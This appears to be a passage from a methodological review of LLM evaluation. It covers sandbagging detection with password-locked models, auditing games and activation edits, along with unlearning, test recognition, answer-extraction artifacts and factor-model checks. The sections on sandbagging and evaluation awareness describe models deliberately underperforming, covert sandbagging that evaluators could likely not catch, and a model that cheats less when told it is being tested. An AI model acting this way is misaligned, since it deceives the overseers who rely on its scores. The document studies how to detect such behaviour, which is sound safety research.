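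To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Wolf and colleagues did this in their retokenization study, where adding a missing pattern back to the model's activity restored most refusals. Cao and colleagues changed nothing inside their models and make no causal claim. The drift just before the answer may cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them.

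### Models with a known hidden capability

Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal because a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. Sandbagging also makes elicitation methods hard to judge. If a method raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, it may have recovered all of the withheld capability or only a small part.

Password-locked models, which underperform unless the prompt contains a password, make it possible to tell. Researchers who know the password can measure the unlocked score, then test how close an elicitation method gets without the password:

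recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If the locked score is 30%, the unlocked score 80% and the score after elicitation 70%, the method has recovered 80% of the gap.

The password also comes close to changing only how the capability is expressed. It changes the score, but it leaves the weights the same and contains no help with the questions. A better prompt or more time to reason might still raise the unlocked score further.

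Evaluators can detect some sandbagging without a password, because the model scores far below chance. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on a science test when told to underperform. Most questions on the test have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A model can score that far below chance by recognising the correct answers and avoiding them, though evaluators should first check that its answers were valid choices. This method can't detect a model that sandbags but still scores at or above chance.

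### How one example can restore performance

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, organised an exercise in which evaluators had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. Two deliberately underperformed on at least one test, and the other three were honest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evaluators classified only one model correctly before they were allowed to train the models, and two afterwards.

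Prompting caused much of the trouble. The evaluators tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, looking for unusually large gains as a sign of sandbagging. But honest models often gained as much as sandbagging ones, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task, and one sandbagging model gained less than some honest models.

Training on a single correct solution worked much better. The evaluators took a stronger model's solution to one test problem, trained the model under test on it repeatedly, and kept the version that scored highest. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the researchers ran the relevant training for one only after the exercise. Training on solutions from other tests did not reliably reveal sandbagging confined to one kind of task. Training the models to refuse less also failed, which suggests that refusal and sandbagging need separate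 checks.

However, the same method sometimes raised honest models' scores. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a smaller one used for comparison gained 10 points on reasoning tasks. A gain of that size therefore doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. The model may have been honest but poor at the format, or one example may have taught it something useful.

The method could also overshoot. On a computer-security test, one sandbagging model scored 13 points higher with its password but about 35 points higher after training on one solution, a recovery of roughly 270%. Either the password did not bring out everything the model could do, or training added something new. In noughts and crosses, many models reached nearly 100%, probably because the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way. The models could win by repeating the moves in the example, so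 training had in effect given them the answer.

Choosing the highest-scoring version also favours versions that scored well by luck. If ten versions could each answer half of all such questions, and each were tested on its own random sample of 100, the best would score about 58% on average. The effect is smaller when all versions take the same test, as here, because an easy or hard set of questions tends to raise or lower all their scores together. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

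### Changing the model's internal activity

An internal edit can elicit a capability with less risk of teaching the answers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compare a model's activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms. They find a direction v along which the two differ, and measure how far along it the honest activity lies on average, a value t. While the model is underperforming, they replace its activity h at a few selected layers with

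h − (h · v)v + t v

This replaces the activity's value along v with the honest value. That value is the same for every question, so it can't give the model information about which answer is right.

In eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the edit recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. Edits along random directions recovered almost nothing. Two to five pairs of honest and underperforming examples were enough to find v.

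The edit works only if it is large enough. In one small model, the value along v was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Le and colleagues varied the inserted value and found that accuracy stayed low until the value was about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, or around +31, and then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero, 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the accuracy gap. Researchers who stopped there might have concluded that the model lacked most of the capability. Le and colleagues think this threshold explains why some earlier attempts at steering failed.

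The edit recovered only 44% of the gap on a Gemma model from an earlier study. It failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose internal activity is disrupted anew each time they run, and a direction found for one kind of sandbagging did not work for another. Evaluators also need some examples of honest performance to find v and t, which they have for a password-locked model but may not have for a model they only suspect of sandbagging.

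### When the methods disagree

Niyigaba and colleagues compared several methods on Mistral models, some password-locked and some circuit-broken. Their own method trains small adjustments to selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Locked base model | Locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
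|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

For the locked models, prompting was the best or nearly the best method, and fine-tuning did badly. This conflicts with Taylor and colleagues' results. The choice of training examples may explain part of the difference. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on a solution from the test on which they wanted to raise its score, while Niyigaba and colleagues drew theirs from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. For the locked base model, the standard deviation across five runs was 17 points.

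Evaluators who tried only fine-tuning would have put the locked base model's ability at about 28%, but it scored 58% when given five examples in the prompt. A failed attempt at elicitation is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent. It makes sense to try several methods and take the highest score as a lower bound on the capability, provided that none of the methods taught the model the answers.

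High recovery in these experiments may not carry over to other models. Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that come to sandbag in some other way. Le and colleagues' result is somewhat reassuring. Their edit recovered about 99% of the gap in a small model that had learned through reinforcement learning to underperform on what looked like tests, though the researchers had still deliberately trained it to do so.

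### Unlearning that suppresses knowledge

Unlearning is supposed to change the capability itself, but it may change only whether the model expresses it. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term, argues that true unlearning must give the same result as retraining the model without the unwanted material, and that other methods are better described as suppression or editing. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models revealed the supposedly forgotten information when researchers reworded or translated the question. Further training can also bring knowledge back. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), it restored much but not all of the lost accuracy, and the shortfall was larger after heavier unlearning. But the training may teach the knowledge again rather than uncover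 it, so researchers should check how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns it. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), inserting the original model's internal activity into an unlearned model brought the knowledge back, but the original model might have supplied it. A direction calculated from the unlearned model alone still recovered part of what was lost, which suggests that some of the knowledge had remained.

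### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not reflect what it does in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error can go in either direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a decodable internal distinction between tests and ordinary use in all six open models it studied, but such a distinction need not affect behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that recognising a test and acting on it vary independently, and that models' statements about being tested have little effect on what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research showing that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests.

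Developers now discuss the problem in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's recognition of tests as a limitation of its alignment results. It also reports that the model could underperform without being caught when testers told it to. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes the card as saying "we would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reports internal signs that test recognition influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But the card gives little idea of how much the model's behaviour changed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this directly for a related model, in a small experiment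 that added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. On a capability benchmark that gives marks for undetected shortcuts, the same line could lower Fable 5.2's score without making it less capable.

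## Answer format and answer extraction

A model can work out the right answer and state it plainly, but still be marked wrong because the extractor doesn't find it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a school science benchmark. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version trained by reinforcement learning ended with `\boxed{B}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer. Both chose B, but an extractor that looks only for the box marks the base model wrong.

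Developers often train models on mathematics problems and then test whether the benefit carries over to other subjects. If the training also teaches a model to box its answers, its scores in those subjects can rise even if its answers are no better.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

To measure this effect, Lyu had each base model and its trained successor answer the same questions, stored everything they wrote, and scored it twice. The first extractor came from public evaluation code. Lyu wrote the second, called the fixed extractor, to accept a stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text. Each extractor gives a gain:

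reported gain = trained model's accuracy − base model's accuracy, using the public extractor

fixed-extractor gain = the same difference, using the fixed extractor

The format gain is the part of the reported gain that disappears under the fixed extractor:

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", then in a few other places. If it finds none, the item counts as wrong. Skipping such items could inflate a model's accuracy, because they might be the hard ones.

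On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, training raised accuracy by 30.6 points under an extractor that reads only the box. Under the fixed extractor, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 88.2%, or 9.8 points. So

format gain = 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points

format share = 20.8 / 30.6 = 68%

Even this share is probably too low. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had given the correct answer in a form the extractor doesn't accept, usually by writing out the whole option on its own line. Counting those 43 as correct would raise the base model's accuracy to 87.0% and reduce the trained model's gain to about one point.

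Other public extractors gave very different gains on the same outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | the box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | the box or a stated answer in the text | +9.8 |

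The simple-evals extractor did badly because it looks for a line that its own prompt asks for, and Lyu used other prompts.

### The pooled result

Lyu combined 46 comparisons, each with one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. The comparisons covered four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights and three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU). The average gain was 22.5 points under the public extractors and 4.0 points under the fixed extractor. The format share, meaning the part of the gain that disappeared under the fixed extractor, was therefore 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 87%.

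The trained models scored higher largely because they boxed more of their answers. Among multiple-choice outputs in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. Cut-off responses don't explain this difference, which was larger on questions where neither model reached the length limit. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer, and the box-only extractors showed almost no gain from formatting.

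The 82% covers only comparisons where the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs. This selection could inflate the share, since a large format gain makes a comparison more likely to qualify. When Lyu included every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain, the share fell to 75%.

Lyu also had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, without showing them the answer key or which model had written each one. A third model settled their disagreements. Based on these readings, the format share was 77%. Where the fixed extractor found a letter, the readings matched it 98.6% of the time. They also turned up answers it had missed, and these were correct more often for the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has checked the responses.

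### How far the result extends

Lyu's result is not an estimate of how much of any published gain comes from format, because Lyu wrote the prompts and applied some of the extractors to benchmarks their developers don't use them for. Extractors that look for a box first account for almost 98% of the pooled reported gain. In the comparisons that used Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads letters in the text, 56% of the gain came from format.

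One trained model's developers reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0% to 56.6%, a gain of 18.6 points. On Lyu's outputs, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor and 3.8 points with the fixed one. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which is part of the code the developers based their evaluation on, gave a loss of 12.2 points. None of these results matches the published gain, so they can't show how much of it was due to format.

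The format share also depends on the prompt. In a pilot with the same pair of models on MMLU, a different prompt gave a format share of 31%, compared with 88% and 86% under the main study's two prompts. With the pilot's prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, so much of the trained model's advantage came from stating an answer at all. The fixed-extractor gain includes this advantage, so it can reflect changes in expression as well as in capability.

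The result also did not hold for a larger model. For Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different method, the format share was 2.1% over nine comparisons. Lyu had decided in advance that a share below 40% for this pair would limit the main claim to models of 7 billion weights or fewer. The base model already boxed 99% of its answers when instructed to, and the trained model boxed only 15% without that instruction. This pair differs from the others in training method as well as size, so the cause is unclear.

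The low format share is partly a coincidence. When the prompt didn't ask for a boxed answer, the public MATH extractor found answers in at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12–19% of the trained model's. The resulting gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points happened to be close to the gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points measured with the fixed extractor, which found answers in most outputs. A format share near zero therefore doesn't show that the public extractor worked properly.

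The fixed extractor can also fail. In a small pilot with a Llama model, the measured score fell 19 points after training because the trained model more often put its answer in places the extractor doesn't check. Among outputs from which the extractor could extract an answer, the model was right slightly more often after training than before.

### Formats a model already uses

Gains from learning the answer format can be large in mathematics too, if the test uses an unfamiliar format. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained and tested a small Qwen model on GSM8K, asking it to put its answer after four hash marks. Its score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, a gain of 64.3 points, under a strict extractor that required the marks. The score rose only 4.6 points under a lenient extractor that fell back on the last number in the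 response.

When Chang and colleagues instead used the boxed answer format for both training and testing, the strict gain was only 6.9 points, probably because the model already tended to box its answers. SmolLM2 did badly with both formats at first and gained about 30 points with either.

Two people also judged a sample of the answers. They put the Qwen model's true gain at 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases were counted. The confidence interval ran from −27 to +30, so this doesn't establish whether the answers improved, but it shows that the strict extractor overstated the gain by at least 34 points.

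Learning one format can make a model worse at using another. Before training, a larger Qwen model used the hash marks in 95% of its responses when asked to. After training that rewarded boxed answers, this rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. If an extractor relies on the marks to find answers, measured accuracy could then fall even if the model's arithmetic hadn't changed.

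Answer extraction can find the requested mark and still return a different answer from the one the model worked out. On MATH-500, one model trained to use hash marks put the correct value in a box but a wrong value after the marks in 67 of 500 responses. In one of these responses, it worked out −50 and then wrote 50 after the marks.

### Under-measured baselines

Chandak and colleagues examined seven reinforcement learning papers and argued that several underestimated how well models did before training. Most of the papers gave lower baseline scores than official releases or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did in those other sources. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low baselines came from poor answer parsing and unsuitable formats, along with differences in sampling settings and length limits.

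The baseline in the experiments with random rewards is disputed. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, while Chandak and colleagues cite 64.3%. Training with random rewards raised the score to 70.8%, which is 21.4 points above the first baseline but only 6.5 points above the second.

However, the true gain may not be 6.5 points. The higher baseline was measured under different test conditions, which might also have raised the trained model's score. If those conditions added 15 points to both models' scores, the gain would still be 21.4 points. Measuring the true gain requires testing both models under the same improved conditions.

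Shao and colleagues later addressed the issue in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, without naming their critics. They acknowledge that papers may report different baselines because models are sensitive to prompts, but say their main results hold across several prompts. The follow-up doesn't settle how much of the original gain a better prompt could have provided.

Extraction may not be the main cause of this disagreement. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, which includes an instruction to box the answer, and Lyu found that Qwen models already box nearly all their answers on MATH-500.

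### Alternatives to extraction

Every method of scoring makes mistakes, but a mistake distorts the gain only if it affects the two models differently. Chang and colleagues express this by comparing an extractor's result with the true accuracy:

measured accuracy = true accuracy + false credit − missed credit

False credit is the share of all responses that are wrong but marked correct, and missed credit is the share that are correct but marked wrong. If there is no false credit and missed credit is 10% for both the base model and the trained one, both scores are 10 points too low but the measured gain is right. If missed credit is instead 30% for the base model and 10% for the trained one, the measured gain is 20 points too high.

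In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found that grading errors cancelled out when they compared models' answers to mathematics problems before and after the models reviewed their own work. A program that recognises equivalent formulas marked about 28% more of the readable answers correct than literal comparison with the answer key did. The estimated effect of the review was the same with either method, because literal comparison missed as many correct answers before the review as after it.

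*Answer probabilities.* Cloze evaluations and similar methods avoid extraction by comparing the probabilities of the options. For an option made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ,

score = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ)

where each probability depends on the question and the preceding tokens. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) points out that this method can't miss an answer because of its wording and gives the same result every time.

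Scoring each option by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities favours short options. An option of one token with probability 0.3 scores higher than an option of three tokens with probability 0.6 each, because 0.6³ is 0.216. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes two corrections, either dividing the score by the number of characters or subtracting the log-probability the option would have without the question.

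Many evaluators list the answer options and compare only the probabilities a model assigns to their letters. The resulting score can be misleading if the model would normally begin its answer with something other than a letter. Verma scored one unchanged model at 75.8% on MMLU with an ordinary prompt, but at 21.1%, worse than guessing, when a chat template came before the position of the answer letter. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token's probabilities often don't match what chat models go on to write, and warned that these probabilities are especially unreliable when a model is likely to refuse.

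Switching to probabilities can also change how models compare. In *Look at the Text* (2024), a Gemma chat model scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% by its written answers, while a Mistral model scored about 53% both ways. Scoring by probability can err in either direction. On a cybersecurity benchmark in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. The method also can't be used with hosted models whose providers don't reveal the necessary probabilities, and it usually doesn't let the model write out its reasoning.

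After a model responds, evaluators can prompt it to restate its final answer. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) reports that this works better than hand-written extraction rules, in benchmark scores and in human evaluation. Higher scores alone wouldn't prove that this method extracts answers more accurately, because the extra prompt might help the model reach an answer.

Chen and colleagues took responses with no readable answer and had the model continue from "Therefore, my final answer is". For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, this produced the correct answer in 63.5% of cases, compared with 19.2% when the model reviewed its work in full. To check the method, they also tried it on responses that already had a readable answer. The model nearly always repeated that answer in eight of ten tests, but did so less than half the time in the other two. They attribute those two low rates to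 the original extractor misreading answers.

Chen and colleagues also forced models to finish existing responses with a valid option letter or number. Reviewing its work had appeared to raise a Qwen model's MMLU score by 14.5 points, but the gain was 5.3 points when answers were forced both before and after the review. They caution that forcing an answer is a new request, so the forced answer may not be one the model had already reached. If a response breaks off before reaching a conclusion, a forced choice among four letters will be right about a quarter of the time by luck.

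*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes that models answer in their own words and that another language model check each response against the correct answer. The checking model can handle wordings that fixed rules miss. But because it is given the correct answer, it might give credit for a vague response. This is a good reason to withhold the correct answer when the task is only to identify which option a response chose, as Lyu did.

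### Checking stored outputs

Extraction is the easiest part of the measurement pathway to check because researchers can change the extractor without changing the model's text. Any difference in the score must then come from how the programs read or mark that text. Checking whether a model misread a question or withheld an answer usually requires a new prompt, further training or access to its internal activity, and any of these might change something else.

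Rescoring saved outputs also takes little computation. Generating the outputs for Lyu's main study took about 30 hours of GPU time, but rescoring them needs only a laptop. Researchers can do this years later, using an extractor that didn't exist when the model wrote its answers.

Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish individual responses as well as average scores, so that others can examine the outputs. Lyu surveyed 18 recent model releases and found 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside the models' training subjects. At least 13 of the 17 took answers from generated text, so they could include gains of unknown size that come from better answer formatting.

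Before training, researchers can check for extraction problems by measuring how often an extractor finds an answer in the base model's outputs. On Lyu's multiple-choice questions, the MATH extractor found an option letter in 29% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs, while the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found one in 88%. With the MATH extractor, training could raise the score substantially just by changing where the model puts its answers.

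Rescoring outputs can't recover an answer the model never gave. If the length limit cut off a response before the model reached a conclusion, researchers have to rerun the model with a higher limit to find out what it would have answered.

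## Comparing effects across items and tests

Rescoring saved outputs isolates the effect of answer extraction, but it can't detect a change in how a model reads items or how often it refuses. A more general check is to compare how much a manipulation raises scores on several tests. Better arithmetic should help most on tests that depend most on arithmetic, whereas tidier answers should help most on those with the strictest extractors. If the gains don't fit the pattern expected from better arithmetic, something else must have changed.

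### Gains in proportion to loadings

Statisticians often describe a group of related tests with a factor model, which treats each score as the sum of a part due to the attribute and a random error:

Xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on test i, and η is the level of the attribute. The loading λᵢ is the change in the expected score when the attribute increases by one unit. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, a loading of 0.8 means an increase of 0.8 standard deviations per unit. The error εᵢ averages zero and doesn't depend on η.

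VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, worked out what follows if a treatment affects the scores only through η. The errors then average zero with or without the treatment, so each group's average score is λᵢ times its average η. Subtracting one average from the other gives

effect on test i = λᵢ × (average η with treatment − average η without)

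The part in brackets is the same for every test. Dividing each effect by its loading must therefore give the same number every time:

effect on test 1 / λ₁ = effect on test 2 / λ₂ = effect on test 3 / λ₃

Suppose that researchers fine-tune two models, A and B, and give both of them three arithmetic tests before and after.

| | Loading | Gain of A | Gain ÷ loading | Gain of B | Gain ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
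| Test 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Test 2 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Test 3 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A half-unit rise in the attribute would produce A's gains. Such a rise alone can't explain B's gains, because one large enough to produce B's gain on test 1 should also have added 0.30 on test 2 and 0.20 on test 3. B's training must have affected some of the scores in another way.

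The loadings can come from the correlations between tests. If η has a variance of 1 and the errors on different tests are unrelated, the covariance of two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests are then enough to find each loading:

λ₁² = Cov(X₁, X₂) × Cov(X₁, X₃) / Cov(X₂, X₃)

For the tests in the table, this is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so λ₁ is 0.8.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt argue that a factor model can fit well even when a treatment acts directly on each score without changing the attribute, because the fit shows only how the scores vary together. They therefore object to the common practice of adding up the scores and ignoring the separate tests whenever the model fits well.

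Their own example is a popular questionnaire on life satisfaction, in which people rate five statements from 1 to 7. The proportionality condition applies to treatments and to anything else related to the answers only through the attribute, so they compared people who died within four years with people who survived. Among 12,135 people, the differences between the two groups' ratings were far from proportional to the loadings. If life satisfaction were a single attribute of this kind, the test statistic would average 4, and the probability of a value as extreme as the observed 57.25 would be about one in 90 billion. An earlier analysis of the same survey may explain this result. Higher ratings on four of the statements went with a 15–28% lower risk of death, but people who agreed with the fifth, that they would change almost nothing about their lives, had nearly the same risk as everyone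 else.

A failed test shows only that one attribute can't account for all the effects. There may be several attributes, or direct effects on particular answers, and VanderWeele and Vansteelandt don't conclude that the questionnaire is bad. Passing doesn't prove that one attribute accounts for the effects, but they would count passes with many different treatments and outcomes as evidence that it does.

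Because the condition doesn't require random assignment, it also applies to comparisons between existing models. On MMLU, for example, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models' lead over older ones was 8.5 times as large with listed options as in the cloze format. One attribute could explain both gaps only if listing the options made the test 8.5 times as sensitive to it. That ratio is very imprecise because the smaller gap could easily be zero.

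### Doing without loadings

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also describe a test that needs no loadings, provided the treatment has at least three levels. Researchers could compare a model before training, after 500 steps and after 1,000. If everything works through one attribute, the gains must keep the same proportions as they grow:

effect on test i at level z = αᵢ × βz

Here αᵢ depends on the test and βz on the amount of training. Gains on three tests of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 after 500 steps and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 after 1,000 would pass, because each gain doubles. If the early gains were instead 0.20, 0.05 and 0, the proportions would have changed during training. This could happen if the model learned the answer format first and the arithmetic later.

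This version is easier to pass. Gains of 0.20, 0.05 and 0 followed by 0.40, 0.10 and 0 also keep their proportions, although B failed in the table with those same final gains. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt present the two conditions as equivalent, but in one direction of the proof they choose the loadings to fit the effects. Passing without known loadings therefore means that some single variable could account for the whole effect, and that variable could be tidiness.

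### Latent treatment effects

Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, use the same model to estimate a latent treatment effect, which is the change that a treatment causes in the attribute itself. An attribute has no natural unit, so they set the loading of one test to 1 and express the effect in that test's units. Every other loading is then relative to that one, and researchers can estimate it in two ways:

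- from the treatment: λⱼ = effect on test j / effect on test 1
- from a further test k: λⱼ = Cov(Xₖ, Xⱼ) / Cov(Xₖ, X₁)

For test 2 in the table, the covariances with test 3 give a ratio of 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75. A's gains also give 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, but B's give 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. Statisticians call a quantity over-identified when they can estimate it from the data in more than one way, and they call a comparison of the estimates an over-identification test.

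The two estimates can also disagree because errors are correlated across tests. Suppose tests 2 and 3 use the same extractor. If the extractor often misses a model's answers, that model will score poorly on both tests, which raises their covariance. If the covariance rises from 0.24 to 0.32, the relative loading of test 2 appears to be 1 instead of 0.75, and even a pure gain in arithmetic will fail the check. The estimate from the treatment doesn't have this problem, as long as the treatment doesn't change the errors.

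Fu and Green applied the test to a trial by Kalla and Broockman, in which canvassers talked to people at their doors about immigration. Some people had a full conversation in which they and the canvasser exchanged personal stories, and others had a shorter conversation without the stories. The outcomes were two indices, one for attitudes towards undocumented immigrants and one for views on policy.

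| | Effect on attitudes | Effect on policy views | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.418 | 0.689 | 1.65 |
| Short conversation | 0.088 | 0.143 | 1.63 |

The best-fitting relative loading across all the data was 1.55, and comparing this fit with a model that allowed separate effects on each index gave a p-value of 0.98. The conversations may well have changed one underlying attitude. But the trial had only 1,578 participants, and both effects of the short conversation were smaller than their standard errors, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate departure from proportionality.

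Fu and Green also tested whether the indices worked the same way in all the groups. If researchers measured one group's distances in miles and the other's in kilometres, a difference between the averages would mean little. Fine-tuning can cause a similar problem. For example, when a length limit stops cutting off a model's answers, its score becomes more sensitive to its arithmetic ability. In the canvassing trial, the p-value for this comparison was 0.171, which they consider a possible concern but not decisive.

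Results from different papers are harder to compare because research teams seldom use the same set of tests. Fu and Green (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes*, simulated two studies with the same true effect. The studies shared one measure, and each had two others that responded nonlinearly to the attribute. Two common methods of combining measures into an index produced false differences between the studies' effects. Principal components analysis, which chooses the weighted average that varies the most, did so in 24.7% of simulations. Inverse covariance weighting, which gives less weight to measures that overlap with others, did so in all of them.

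Their earlier linear method, which expresses everything in units of the shared measure, did so in 1.2% of simulations, and a new method that allows for curved relationships did so in 0.6%. They still advise starting with the linear method because the new one is less stable and needs more data. The simpler lesson for people who train models is to include at least one benchmark that other teams also use.

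### Right-or-wrong items

The factor model suits scores that can take many values. A single benchmark item has only two outcomes, and a model's chance of success can't rise above 100%. Fu and Green suggest summing items into indices, so a researcher with 1,000 items might make ten tests of 100. In their simulations with 5 to 20 items per index, the relationship between the index score and the attribute came closer to a straight line as the number of items grew.

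The alternative is to use a model designed for single items. In the Rasch model, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the test taker's ability θ and the item's easiness bᵢ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + bᵢ

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. If ability rises by 1, the log-odds rise by 1 on every item, whatever its easiness.

The same gain in ability can raise accuracy by different amounts on different items. For example, a model might get three items right 73%, 50% and 27% of the time, which correspond to log-odds of 1, 0 and −1. If training raises its ability by one unit, the rates become 88%, 73% and 50%. These are increases of 15, 23 and 23 percentage points, so someone who looked only at percentages might think the training had helped less with the easiest item.

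Now suppose the model's ability stays the same, but its evaluators fix an extractor that missed 40% of stated answers. Before the fix, each measured rate was 0.6 times the true rate.

| True success rate | 73% | 50% | 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before the repair | 44% | 30% | 16% |
| Measured after the repair | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Rise in percentage points | 29 | 20 | 11 |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

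The log-odds rise most on the easiest item. For a true success rate p, the general formula is

rise = log((1 − 0.6p) / (0.6 × (1 − p)))

Fixing the extractor raises the log-odds of a correct score by about 0.51 on an item the model almost never solves. The increase grows without limit as p, the model's true probability of solving the item, approaches 1, because the faulty extractor capped measured accuracy at 60% even on the easiest items. The calculation assumes that the extractor missed right answers at random and never gave credit for wrong ones.

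The contrast almost disappears if all the items are hard. For true success rates of 10%, 5% and 2%, the repair raises the log-odds by 0.55, 0.53 and 0.52, which looks almost exactly like a gain in ability. The check therefore needs items that are easy for the model as well as hard ones.

Guessing can also make a uniform gain in knowledge look uneven across items. Suppose every item has four options and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its success rate is then 0.25 + 0.75k, where k is its chance of knowing. If k starts at 73%, 50% and 27% on three items and the log-odds of knowing rise by 1 on each, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 0.95, 0.86 and 0.70. The easiest item again gains the most, even though only the model's knowledge has changed. Researchers who use multiple-choice questions should therefore allow for guessing before attributing this pattern to the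 extractor.

The Rasch model also assumes that every item separates strong and weak test takers equally well. A more general model gives each item its own discrimination aᵢ and difficulty dᵢ:

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ × (θ − dᵢ)

A gain in ability then raises each item's log-odds in proportion to aᵢ, so dividing each rise by aᵢ should give the same number for every item. This is the same proportionality check as before, with discrimination in place of the loading.

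### Effects on single items

Researchers in education have begun to estimate a separate effect for every item. Gilbert, Himmelsbach and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Item-Level Outcome Data*, did this for 75 datasets from 48 randomised trials, with 5.8 million answers in all. They extended the Rasch model with a term for each item:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + bᵢ + ζᵢT

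T is 1 for people who received the treatment and 0 for everyone else. The ability θ already includes the treatment's average effect, so ζᵢ is any additional effect, positive or negative, on item i. If the treatment works only through ability, every ζᵢ is zero.

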